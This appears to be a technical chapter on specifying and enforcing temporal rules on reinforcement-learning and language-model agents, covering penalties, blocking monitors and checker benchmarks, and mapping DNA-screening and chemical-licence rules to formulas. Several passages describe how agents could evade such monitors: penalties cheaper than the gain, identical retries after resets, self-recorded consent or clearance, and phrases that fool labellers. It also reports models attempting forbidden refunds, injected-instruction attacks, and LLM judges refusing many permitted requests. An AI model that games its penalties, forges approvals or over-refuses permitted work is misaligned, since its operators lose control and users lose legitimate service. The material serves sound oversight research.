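The machine for the order desk penalizes every shipment of a held order. In practice, the labelling function may miss some flags, or the penalty may depend on an audit that covers only some orders. If a violation is worth *g* and a penalty *P* applies with probability *d*, the expected profit from the violation is *g* − *dP*, which is positive whenever *g* exceeds *dP*. With *g* = 10, *P* = 50 and *d* = 0.1, the expected penalty is 5, so shipping a held order earns 5 on average. If the only alternative is to earn nothing, the optimal policy is to ship the order, and better training makes the agent more likely to do so.

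Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic reward machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected outputs are always equal. A penalty of 50 that applies to a certain kind of shipment one time in ten therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as a fee of 5 on every shipment of that kind. Even if the designer meant the 50 as a ban, it is mathematically equivalent to a fee.

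Delay further reduces the penalty's value. If an audit always finds the violation but the penalty arrives 20 steps after the shipment, its value at the time of the shipment is 50 × 0.9²⁰, or about 6, when γ = 0.9. That is less than the 10 the agent gains. With both delay and a 10% detection rate, the expected penalty is about 0.6, and the designer would need a penalty of more than 820 to make the violation unprofitable. Raising γ to 0.99 helps, because a penalty of 50 is then worth about 41 after 20 steps. If the agent learns from recorded runs, the designer can also wait for the audit and then enter the penalty at the step of the shipment.

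Because of discounting, a certain but delayed violation can carry a smaller expected penalty than an unlikely immediate one. Suppose one plan has a 20% chance of an immediate violation and is safe afterwards, while another leads to a certain violation 20 steps later. With *P* = 50 and γ = 0.9, the expected discounted penalty is 10 for the first plan and about 6 for the second, so the agent prefers the second.

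Alur and colleagues show that discounted rewards cannot solve this problem in general. For any discounted reward machine fixed in advance, there are transition probabilities for which an optimal policy fails to maximise the probability of keeping a "never B" rule. This holds even if the reward can depend on the entire history. Long-run average rewards avoid the problem for safety rules of this kind. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 forever after. A run that breaks the rule has a long-run average of 0, however late the violation comes, and a run that never breaks it has an average of 1, so the expected average equals the probability of never breaking the rule.

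### Ways to strengthen a penalty

A larger penalty can deter violations, but the designer has to know roughly how much a violation could be worth and how often the system would catch it, and false alarms limit how high the penalty can go. At the order desk with immediate penalties and *d* = 0.1, any penalty above 100 makes violations unprofitable. Suppose the labelling function also wrongly marks 1% of legitimate shipments as violations. A penalty of 1,000 then averages 10 per legitimate shipment, which cancels the entire profit, and with any higher penalty the best policy is to ship nothing. The usable range is therefore between 100 and 1,000. There is no usable range if the labelling function flags legitimate shipments as often as it catches real violations.

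A designer can also end the run at the first violation, as in the office experiments, where breaking a decoration led to a terminal state with no reward. This penalizes the agent by the future reward it loses. If it would otherwise earn 1 per step indefinitely, the loss is 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 when γ = 0.9. The penalty is zero when the agent has nothing left to earn, as at the order desk, where a shipment ends the run anyway, and termination becomes a reward if the agent expects only negative rewards from then on.

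Another approach separates the rule from the reward: the agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit on its expected number of violations, such as 0.01 per run. The limit stays the same however much reward a violation brings. Separate quantities can also express tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a Markov reward with several dimensions can characterize any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the form that the agent must file at exactly one office, one dimension could require at least one filing and another could allow at most one.

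A budget still permits some violations unless it is zero, and a zero budget may be impossible to meet if every policy carries some risk. A budget also covers only the violations that the system detects. If the system detects one violation in ten, a budget of 0.01 detected violations per run allows 0.1 actual violations per run.

The last option is to remove the action by deleting *ship* from the available actions in the Q-learning table whenever the machine is in *held*. The agent then can't ship in that state, whatever the values of *g* and *P*. A shield also removes actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Unlike a penalty, the block stays in force after training, when the agent no longer receives rewards and relies only on what it has learned.

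Removal depends on correct labels too. If the monitor detects only one held order in ten, nine out of ten forbidden shipments go through, and the agent loses nothing on the blocked ones. An attempt is then worth 9 on average, more than the 5 it was worth under the penalty. Combining the two measures works better. If the monitor blocks a fraction *d* of attempts and the designer penalizes each blocked attempt by *P*, an attempt is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dP*. With *g* = 10 and *P* = 50, this is negative once the monitor detects more than one attempt in six, whereas the penalty alone requires more than one in five.

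Blocking can't make an agent perform a duty, but a reward can encourage it to, so a sensible approach is to block the prohibited actions that a monitor can reliably recognise and use rewards for everything else.

### Why "never B" is hard to learn as a goal

A designer could avoid numerical penalties by training the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying the LTL formula. A violation would then count the same whenever it happened, and no reward could offset it. But for most formulas, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result within a number of trials known in advance.

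Suppose a device has two settings, one that never fails and one that fails with probability *p* at each step. The agent knows neither *p* nor which setting is which, and it must satisfy G ¬*fail*. It satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it always uses the reliable setting, but with probability 0 if it always uses the other, because the device will eventually fail however small *p* is.

The agent can test the settings before it commits to a policy. Until it sees a failure, it has no evidence about which setting is reliable and can only guess. The chance of seeing no failure in *N* trials is at least (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, and for one of the two possible arrangements the agent will then guess wrong at least half the time. To keep the overall chance of a wrong choice below δ, it needs

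*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 trials if *p* is 0.1, 161 if *p* is 0.01 and 1,609 if *p* is 0.001. Since *p* is unknown and could be even smaller, no fixed number of trials is enough.

This example is simplified from one in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021). A formula is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of trials that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula.

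"Never B" fails this test because B could always come later. All four rules of the order desk also fail, including the one with a three-step deadline, because a flag could appear at any time. Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms on environments of this kind, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001 in the simplest one. The number of samples the algorithms needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as *p* fell.

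Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety rules are not PAC-learnable, and traced the difficulty to a lack of robustness. If an agent's estimates of the transition probabilities are slightly off, the agent may mistake the unreliable setting for the reliable one, and its probability of keeping the rule then drops from 1 to 0. With discounted rewards, a small error in the estimates causes only a small loss.

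A finite horizon makes the problem learnable. Suppose the device only has to work for 100 steps and a policy within 0.1 of the best is good enough. If *p* is below about 0.00105, the device survives 100 steps with probability at least 90% even on the unreliable setting, so either choice is acceptable. If *p* is higher, the agent can test one setting 2,186 times and keep it only if it never fails. The chance that this test misses an unreliable setting is at most 10%. The number of tests depends only on the horizon, ε and δ.

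Discounting has a similar effect, and efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Discounting makes learning possible by giving distant failures almost no weight. If the penalty for a failure is 50 and γ = 0.9, a setting that fails once in 1,000 steps has an expected discounted penalty of only 0.5, so an agent that picks it counts as nearly optimal. The guarantee applies to the discounted penalty, so an agent can satisfy it and still fail.

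Yang and colleagues list other options. An algorithm can return its best guarantee so far, which may be worthless, or it can rely on extra knowledge of the environment, such as a minimum for every non-zero transition probability. For example, if the agent knew that *p* was at least 0.001, 2,302 trials of one setting without a failure would be enough for 90% confidence. Researchers have since looked for more general conditions. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states one such condition in its title, and *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents an algorithm for LTL, which by the theorem must rely on more than ε, δ and the size of the environment.

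These limits apply when a violation depends on unknown probabilities in the environment, as with the unreliable device. At the order desk, shipping a held order always breaks the rule, and the designer knows this before training begins. A monitor that can block *ship* therefore doesn't need to learn anything about the rule.

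## Checking order rules on language-model agents

To block *ship* at the right time, a monitor must track whether anyone has flagged the order. At the order desk, flags arrive as ready-made events. A language-model agent produces only text and tool calls, so current systems use a labelling function to turn these into events and a deterministic checker, which contains no language model, to track their sequence.

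Four recent systems work this way. Alamdari and colleagues built TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which audits logs and monitors live agents. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, checks each tool call before it runs. AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, uses the same set of rules to score finished runs, block calls and train models. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which blocks calls and scores recorded runs. Each of its "contracts" pairs an LTLf formula for what the agent must do with one for what its surroundings must provide, such as a working approval service.

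| System | Where the labels come from | Checker | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | a language model reads each step | formula progression | a delivery puzzle, a cooking game, simulated science lessons |
| Agent-C | tool calls, results and database lookups | a logic solver | simulated customer service |
| AgentLTL | tool calls and results | direct evaluation of the formula | arithmetic tools |
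| ContrAgent | pattern matching on calls, results and messages | formula progression | simulated customer service, recorded agent runs |

None of these tests involved a hazardous laboratory. The closest was ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science, where TRAC's agents measured temperatures and mixed paint.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that whenever TRAC reports "violated" or "satisfied", the verdict holds whatever the agent does next, provided the labelling function finds every relevant proposition and never adds a false one. Even then, TRAC can answer "undecided" when the outcome is already settled, because progression overlooks some contradictions.

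### Language models as judges of order

A simpler design would drop the checker and give a language model the whole log along with the rules in English. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two designs on logs from agents in three environments. In a delivery puzzle, an agent moved 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". A cooking game had four rules, one of which allowed the agent to pick up the knife only if it then cut something within four steps. A science simulation had five rules, including a precedence rule requiring the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

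The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. TRAC with a language model as its labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small labelling model, it beat the largest models used as judges. Also giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their performance, so their main difficulty was following the order of events rather than recognising the events.

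The answer key for this test came from running TRAC on exact labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, and the test could not reveal a formula that misstated its rule. The judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the strongest models.

A second experiment tested only the models' reasoning about order. The models read synthetic logs of random animals, shapes, colours and numbers, and decided whether each log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A happens and B happens at some later step. The smaller models began to make more mistakes when the gap between A and B reached about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell nearly to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. Frontier models stayed accurate on this rule, but on a complex rule with 16 alternative chains of events,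 their accuracy also fell as the gap grew.

Accuracy fell similarly when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and when each step contained more facts. Neither using more precise English nor adding the LTL formula reliably helped. However, the models had to answer without tools. A model that can write and run a short program could check the simple rule exactly, but the program would then be doing the checking.

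### Refusing a tool call before it runs

Agent-C labels each proposed call without a language model, by reading the call's name and arguments and looking up facts such as who owns an order. It then adds the call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation complies. If none does, the agent has to generate a different call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard only the faulty part of the call, but with a closed model it has to prompt again from the start. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives an error message.

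In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy in Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt forbade this, but the model tried to issue the refund anyway. Agent-C compared the PayPal account with the order's recorded payment method and blocked the call.

Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Over all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The next table shows the results for each kind of task.

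| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, adversarial retail | 23.5% | 100% | – | – |
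| GPT-5, adversarial retail | 70.6% | 100% | – | – |

A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Preventing a violation can therefore raise the success rate even if the agent completes no more tasks. On the adversarial retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the customer's harmful plan 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

The 100% figure means that the recorded tool calls conformed to the written formulas. Agent-C allows a call only if the solver finds that the trace can still comply, so this result follows from the design, and the experiment confirms that the software worked as intended. The experiment didn't test whether the formulas captured the whole policy, and they don't cover what the agent writes to the customer. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

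Some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit consent. The customer gives this consent in the text of the conversation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called *action_confirmed* that records it in the trace. If an agent called this tool without asking the customer, the trace would show consent that the customer never gave, and the agent's next action would count as following the rule.

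### Testing against a separate answer key

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark. SOPBench has its own labels for which requests the procedures permit, so the result is more informative than a score based on the contracts. They ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. In the table, "success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

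| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The two methods that relied on a language model's judgement refused many permitted requests. For procedures with ten or more conditions, the agent with rules in its prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety score fell to 45% with rules in the prompt but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate still fell to 68%, because a checker doesn't improve an agent's ability to complete tasks.

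SOPBench was a favourable test because it supplies each procedure as a structured tree of conditions. Xiao and colleagues could compile those trees into contracts and largely avoid translating from English, a step where many errors arise.

In a replay of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught only about 75%. Correcting every error in the most influential label raised this to 75.4%. The remaining runs violated requirements that the contracts didn't cover. When tool logs are exact, the choice of rules can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the labels.

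A conformance score also depends heavily on which rules are on that list. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required every attempt to follow 37 policy rules, the figure was 0% in all three domains. Nearly all of the successful runs broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%.

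ContrAgent also showed limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark where emails and search results contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A contract blocked actions on targets that came from such text unless the task called for them. In replays of recorded runs from 22 models, this cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call but, for example, gave the attacker's answer in its reply or abandoned its task.

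### What to do after a violation

A refusal leaves open what the agent does next. Elkoussy and Perez compared three settings with the same rules:

- *Baseline*: the agent runs freely, and the checker scores the trace afterwards.
- *Block-and-warn*: the checker blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, it goes through.
- *Soft-block*: the checker blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

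The tasks came from 12 templates, such as "process every item in a list, then add up the results", at five levels of difficulty. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names like *tool_a*, so the agents could not guess the procedure from them. Each of the seven models made 360 runs per setting. The scores below are the weighted share of rules that the models followed.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
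|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models and slightly hurt two that already scored well. It raised the models' average score from 0.76 to 0.85, while soft-block lowered it to 0.75. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but their scores show this for only three. An agent whose run has ended can't make the calls the procedure still requires, so it breaks those rules too. Elkoussy and Perez add that stopping halfway through an irreversible procedure can itself do harm.

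Accuracy was a poor predictor of compliance. In the baseline setting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94% of the time but passed 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.874 but answered correctly 43% of the time.

No setting can enforce an "eventually" rule during the run, because the agent could still satisfy it later. AgentLTL checks such rules after the run. Agent-C checks for unfinished duties when the agent tries to end the session and records that the session ended in error if any remain. ContrAgent reminds the agent of each unfinished duty at that point and counts the run as a failure if the agent still does nothing.

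Alamdari and colleagues tried to intervene earlier with a predictive version of TRAC, which repeatedly simulates the agent's next three steps and acts when a violation looks likely. They tested three interventions. The first sampled five outputs and kept the one with the fewest predicted violations, the second added the rule at risk of being broken to the prompt, and the third replaced the agent's action with one from a copy of the model whose only task was to obey the rules. For every model in every environment, at least one intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best intervention varied, so an operator would have to test them on their own agent.

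### Compliance scores as a training reward

AgentLTL can also use its compliance score to train a model. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

A run that follows most of the rules earns partial credit, so the model gets a training signal even when it fails the task. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples. Half of the reward was for compliance with the rules, a quarter for the correctness of the answer, and a quarter for the similarity of the trace to a reference solution.

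| Test tasks | Correct answers before training | Correct answers after training | Compliance before training | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patterns (39 tasks) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 62.8% | 80.3% |
| New tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 77.5% |

On patterns absent from the training data, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the model had stopped cycling through tools without making progress. One template, which combined nested loops with branching, stayed at 0% correct.

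The experiment suggests that a model can learn to follow procedures in general, but it used only one small model. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score, because the reward included the answer and the reference solution as well.

Partial credit is a weakness when the rule is a prohibition. In Elkoussy and Perez's example, the rules have a total weight of 46.5, and the rule on the overall sequence has a weight of 4. A run that broke only that rule would still score 0.91. If the rule were "never ship a flagged order", shipping one would lower the compliance part of the reward by about 0.04, while a correct answer raises another part by more than 0.2. As with any penalty, the model can learn to break the rule when the reward it gains exceeds the reward it loses.

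### How labelling errors add up

Tool logs make some labels nearly exact, but others require a judgement about text. Alamdari and colleagues used language models as labellers, which were right about 98% or 99% of the time in the science simulation, 87% to 99% in the cooking game, and only 77% to 79% in the delivery puzzle.

Suppose a labeller recognises each event 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. To detect a violation of "never B after A", it must recognise both events. It does so with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, so it misses about one violation in ten. For "never A, then B, then C", the probability of detection falls to 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. If B in the two-event rule is a tool call that the monitor reads directly from the log, only A is uncertain and the probability rises to 0.95. This is a good reason to write prohibitions so that the forbidden event is a tool call.

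False alarms accumulate over a long run. Suppose that at each step the labeller has a 0.1% chance of reporting an A that did not happen. The probability of at least one false A within 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

One false detection of A bans B permanently, so after 1,000 steps the agent is more likely than not to be under a mistaken ban. To keep the probability of a mistaken ban below 5% over those 1,000 steps, the labeller could produce no more than about one false alarm in 19,500 steps. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, a mistaken ban would be more likely than not after 69 steps.

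The same error has different consequences under different rules:

| Rule | The labeller misses a real A | The labeller reports a false A |
|---|---|---|
| Never B after A | a forbidden B goes through | the monitor bans B permanently |
| No B until A | the monitor keeps blocking a permitted B | B goes through without an A |
| Whenever A happens, B must follow | nobody notices if B is missing | the monitor demands an unnecessary B |

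For "do not ship before screening", the dangerous error is a false *screen*. At the same 0.1% rate, there is a 63% chance that the monitor would allow an unscreened shipment after 1,000 steps. An operator should therefore tune the labeller separately for each proposition, with a low threshold for reporting a flag and a high threshold for reporting a screening. A proposition that triggers one rule and lifts another may need two labels with different thresholds.

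Assuming that a labeller's errors are independent is optimistic. A language model that misunderstands a phrase once will probably misunderstand it again, so if an order contains the same warning sign twice, the model will probably miss both more often than the 0.25% expected from independent errors. Someone who wants to evade the monitor can also look for such phrases. If two labellers' errors were independent, requiring them to agree would cut false alarms from one in a thousand steps to one in a million, but they would recognise only 90% of real events. False alarms would fall much less if the labellers were language models that make the same mistakes.

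### Resets and human clearance

Resetting the monitor can limit the damage from a false label. One version of TRAC returns to the original formula after each verdict, so that an auditor can count violations instead of seeing only the first. Under "never B after A", a false A then causes at most one false report. But the reset also erases real flags. On the trace "screen, flag, ship, ship", the monitor reports the first shipment, loses the flag when it resets, and accepts the second shipment.

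Resets are better suited to auditing than to enforcement. In a monitor that blocks actions, they would be a serious flaw, because an agent could attempt a forbidden shipment, be refused, and succeed on the second attempt. AgentLTL's block-and-warn setting has a similar gap, since it lets an identical retry through. Elkoussy and Perez found that agents rarely retried this way, but their arithmetic tasks gave the agents little reason to.

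The other remedy is to let a person lift the ban, which turns the rule into "no B after A unless C" but takes up the reviewer's time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a day, with one real flag and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The reviewer then sees about ten false flags for every real one, and people who mostly see false alarms tend to approve too quickly. If the reviewer wrongly clears 2% of real flags, the chance of catching a real one falls from 95% to about 93%. The operator can reduce the workload by asking for a review only when the agent tries to ship a held order.

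An operator who wants to keep the permanent ban can instead let the reviewer delete flags that were labelling mistakes, but not release orders that were correctly flagged. The monitor then has to replay the corrected trace, so it must store the trace and not just the automaton's current state. In either case, the reviewer's decision must reach the monitor through a channel that the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent could lift its own ban by recording the clearance itself, as it records consent with *action_confirmed*.

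## Synthesis and procurement rules that fit the templates

Governments and laboratories already have rules similar to the order desk's. Suppliers of synthetic DNA must screen an order before shipping it, sellers of certain chemicals must check a licence before each sale, and a robot arm must not reach into a machine while its door is closed. These rules can be translated into the templates with little loss, but translating each one requires choices that the English wording leaves open.

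### The US policy on synthetic DNA

Biologists order DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) from companies that build them to a sequence the customer sends, or make them in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer. The length of a sequence is its number of building blocks, or nucleotides. Suppliers compare orders against *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

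In the United States, this screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies and the government reacted in a series of steps after a 2002 experiment showed that gene synthesis could be misused. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes federal guidance that only advises makers of benchtop machines to identify sequences of concern before synthesis and verify their customers. A White House framework followed in 2024 but relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

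On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the policy. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy any synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers", which must meet the policy's requirements on screening, customers, reports and records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the screening standards and verify the *screeners*, the services that check the sequences. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals.

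The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. Counting from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027, which matches the October 2027 date NTI gives for full force.

The formulas in the next table are one reading of the policy's duties as described in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions by NTI and CITI Program. The policy itself does not contain these formulas. Each purchase, order, machine job or record has its own trace.

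| Rule in plain words | Template and formula | Kind | Events to log | Who can block the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only from Adherent Suppliers | absence: G(*buy* → *listed*) | safety | the purchase, and whether the supplier is on the list at that moment | the buyer's purchasing system |
| Screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides | precedence: G((*ship* ∧ *long*) → O *screen*) | safety | the order's length, the verified screener's result, the shipment | the supplier |
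| Verify the customer | precedence: G(*ship* → O *verify*) | safety | the verification, the shipment | the supplier |
| A benchtop machine refuses any job that a verified screener has not authorized | precedence: G(*run* → O *authorize*) | safety | the authorization, the start of the job | the machine |
| Report flagged orders | response: G(*flag* → F *report*) | liveness, until there is a deadline | the flag, the report | nobody |
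| Keep records for at least eight years | no B after A unless C: G(*record* → (¬*delete* W *expire*)) | safety | the record's creation and deletion, the end of the eight years | the records system |

The buying rule needs no memory because it concerns a single step. The purchasing system only has to look up the supplier in the public list, which the health department will maintain with the Department of Agriculture. Under the policy, a recipient that violates the rule can immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. An institution whose researchers and agents all buy through one system can prevent violations by having that system refuse prohibited purchases.

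The screening duty could also be a response rule, under which every long order must eventually be screened, even if the customer cancels it an hour later. The table uses the precedence reading because cancelling an order does not violate it and the supplier can enforce it by holding the shipment. The proposition *screen* is true only if a NIST-verified screener has returned a result. Until NIST verifies a screener, *screen* cannot be true, so a supplier who switched this monitor on today would ship no long orders.

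A supplier who wants to hold flagged orders until a reviewer clears them also needs the rule G(*ship* → ¬(¬*clear* S *flag*)), as in the order desk example.

Customer verification poses a different problem because a customer may place many orders, and each order has its own trace. If the supplier verified the customer during an earlier order, the new trace contains no *verify* and the monitor blocks the shipment. The supplier can verify the customer again for each order, or the software can copy a valid verification into each new trace, in which case somebody has to decide how long a verification remains valid.

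### Reports and records

NTI explains that under NSTM-6, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns that remain unresolved. An agent that handles orders for a supplier is therefore mainly subject to a rule of the form G(*unresolved* → F *report*). A concern that is unresolved today might be resolved tomorrow, so the rule needs a time limit to determine when *unresolved* becomes true. F *report* also lacks a time limit. NIST will standardize timelines and procedures for reporting, after which both limits can be added and the duty can become a safety property.

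Most of the record-keeping rule is a prohibition on deleting, although it looks like a duty. Its shortest bad prefix is "record, delete", and the records system can block the deletion. The timer event *expire* occurs eight years after the record's creation and lifts the ban without requiring anyone to delete the record, which is consistent with the rule's "at least".

Without the timer event, the formula would have to count time steps. At one step per day, eight years is about 2,922 steps, and the automaton would need a state for each. With *expire* it needs only three states, but the labelling function now has to track the time, so the rule depends on a clock that stays correct through eight years of restarts and software updates.

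Blocking deletions doesn't protect a record from a failed disk or ensure that anyone created it. A supplier can add another precedence rule, G(*ship* → O *record*), to stop orders from shipping without a screening record.

### Licence checks and the 24-hour report

EU Regulation 2019/1148 covers explosives precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that could be misused to make explosives, and lists them in its annexes. Members of the public may buy the restricted ones only if their country has a licensing system and has granted them a licence. Businesses that need the chemicals for their work can buy them without a licence, but the seller has to check who they are. The formulas below are again a reading of the law and have no legal force.

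| Rule in plain words | Template and formula | Kind | Events to log | Who can block the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the identity and licence of a member of the public for each transaction (Article 8) | alternate precedence: (¬*sell* W *check*) ∧ G(*sell* → N(¬*sell* W *check*)) | safety | every check, every sale | the seller |
| Obtain a business customer's details for each transaction, unless the seller verified them within the past year and the transaction is not unusual (Article 8) | precedence with an expiry date: G(*sell* → (*new* ∨ (¬*unusual* ∧ (¬*expire* S *verify*)))) | safety | verifications, the end of each year, sales and whether they are unusual | the seller |
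| Report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours (Article 9) | response with a deadline: G(*suspect* → (¬*late* W *report*)) | safety | the suspicion, the report, the end of the 24 hours | nobody |

The words "for each transaction" require alternate precedence, which is stricter than the precedence rules in the US table. For example, the trace "check, sell, sell" breaks the licence rule at step 3. An agent trained or monitored on the weaker formula would look compliant as long as every customer bought only once.

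For business customers, the regulation settles the question that customer verification raised in the US case by making a verification last one year, provided the new transaction does not deviate significantly from earlier ones. In the formula, *new* means the seller has obtained the customer's details for this transaction, and *verify* refers to an earlier verification. The part ¬*expire* S *verify* is true while the latest verification is less than a year old. The software must restart the timer at each verification, or a timer from an earlier verification could run out and invalidate a recent one. The label *unusual* requires judgement, and a labeller that misses unusual transactions allows sales based on old information.

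The 24-hour rule uses the same template as "once flagged, never ship unless cleared". The forbidden event is *late*, a timer event that occurs 24 hours after the suspicion, and a report lifts the ban on it. If a seller becomes suspicious at 9:00 on Monday and reports at 8:00 on Tuesday, the rule is satisfied. If the seller has not reported by 9:00 on Tuesday, the trace is a bad prefix. An engineer could write the deadline with the "next" operator instead, as at the order desk, but with one step per minute the formula would need 1,440 alternatives.

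As with any clock-time deadline, the monitor can only alert a person beforehand or file the report itself. The regulation calls for the customer's identity, if possible, and all the details that made the transaction suspicious. A monitor that files reports therefore needs the agent's reasons as well as the event *suspect*.

The regulation also covers attempted transactions, so a report is still due after a seller refuses a suspicious sale (the trace "suspect, refuse"). Sellers *may* refuse such sales, but a permission has no corresponding formula, so a company that wants its agent always to refuse them must add its own prohibition.

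The 24-hour clock starts when the seller considers the transaction suspicious, so an agent that never suspects anybody satisfies the formula on every trace. The regulation addresses this separately by requiring sellers to have appropriate procedures for detecting suspicious transactions. Judging whether those procedures are good enough requires evaluating the labelling function, which cannot be done from the order of events in one trace.

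Sellers must also keep business customers' details for 18 months after a transaction. The formula is the same as for the eight-year US records, with a different timer.

### Interlocks in automated laboratories

An interlock makes an action impossible while some condition fails. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens. Laboratories have used interlocks for much longer than they have used AI agents, and many are simple safety properties:

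| Rule in plain words | Template and formula | Kind | Events to log | Who can block the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot arm enters a device only while the door is open | absence: G(*enter* → *open*) | safety | the arm's command, the door sensor's reading | the arm's controller |
| The door does not close while the arm is inside | no B after A unless C: G(*close* → ¬(¬*leave* S *enter*)) | safety | the arm's entry and exit, the command to close | the door's controller |
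| The agent injects a sample only while the researcher has enabled the instrument | precedence that the researcher can revoke: G(*inject* → (¬*disable* S *enable*)) | safety | the switch's position, the injection command | the instrument's software |
| The user approves each operation that changes something | alternate precedence: (¬*change* W *approve*) ∧ G(*change* → N(¬*change* W *approve*)) | safety | every approval, every such operation | the agent's software |

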